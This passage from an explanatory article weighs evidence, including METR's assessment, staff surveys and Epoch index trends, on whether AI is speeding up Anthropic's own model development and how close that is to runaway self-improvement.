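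The 26 percent figure is more relevant to the argument because it covers work that Claude leads, not just code it writes. But Anthropic used Claude models to produce the figure. AI judgement about research has also improved. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which Anthropic compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of its staff. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models.

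People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at estimating the effect. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions. The later figure of 12 comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which attributes it partly to informal polls on Slack, an office chat service.

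The most important test is whether models improve faster, since it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

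Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that publishing it could have helped other companies go faster.

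Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On the group's main index, the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, before AI could do much research. METR's comparison period begins at about that time, so the recent doubling is in addition to the earlier speedup.

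METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the recent doubling. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If so, AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is far below 12, either because staff overestimate how much AI helps them or because other parts of research, such as waiting for experiments, have not sped up as much. Even so, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, although it changed its mind about this several times as it learned more.

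A doubling becomes a runaway only if each improvement speeds up research enough to bring about the next one sooner, without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if every extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Over roughly the same period, staff went from getting little or no measurable benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. Even if their reports are accurate, that is a gain of about 9 percent a point.

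The 12-fold figure is more recent, but it comes from models that are also more capable. The gain since early 2025 would average 15 percent a point only if Anthropic's best internal model were no more than two points ahead of Opus 4.8, and it is almost certainly further ahead. The rate may have risen recently, though. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported only half as large a gain. If the newer model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, the latest increase was more than 15 percent a point, at least according to an informal poll.
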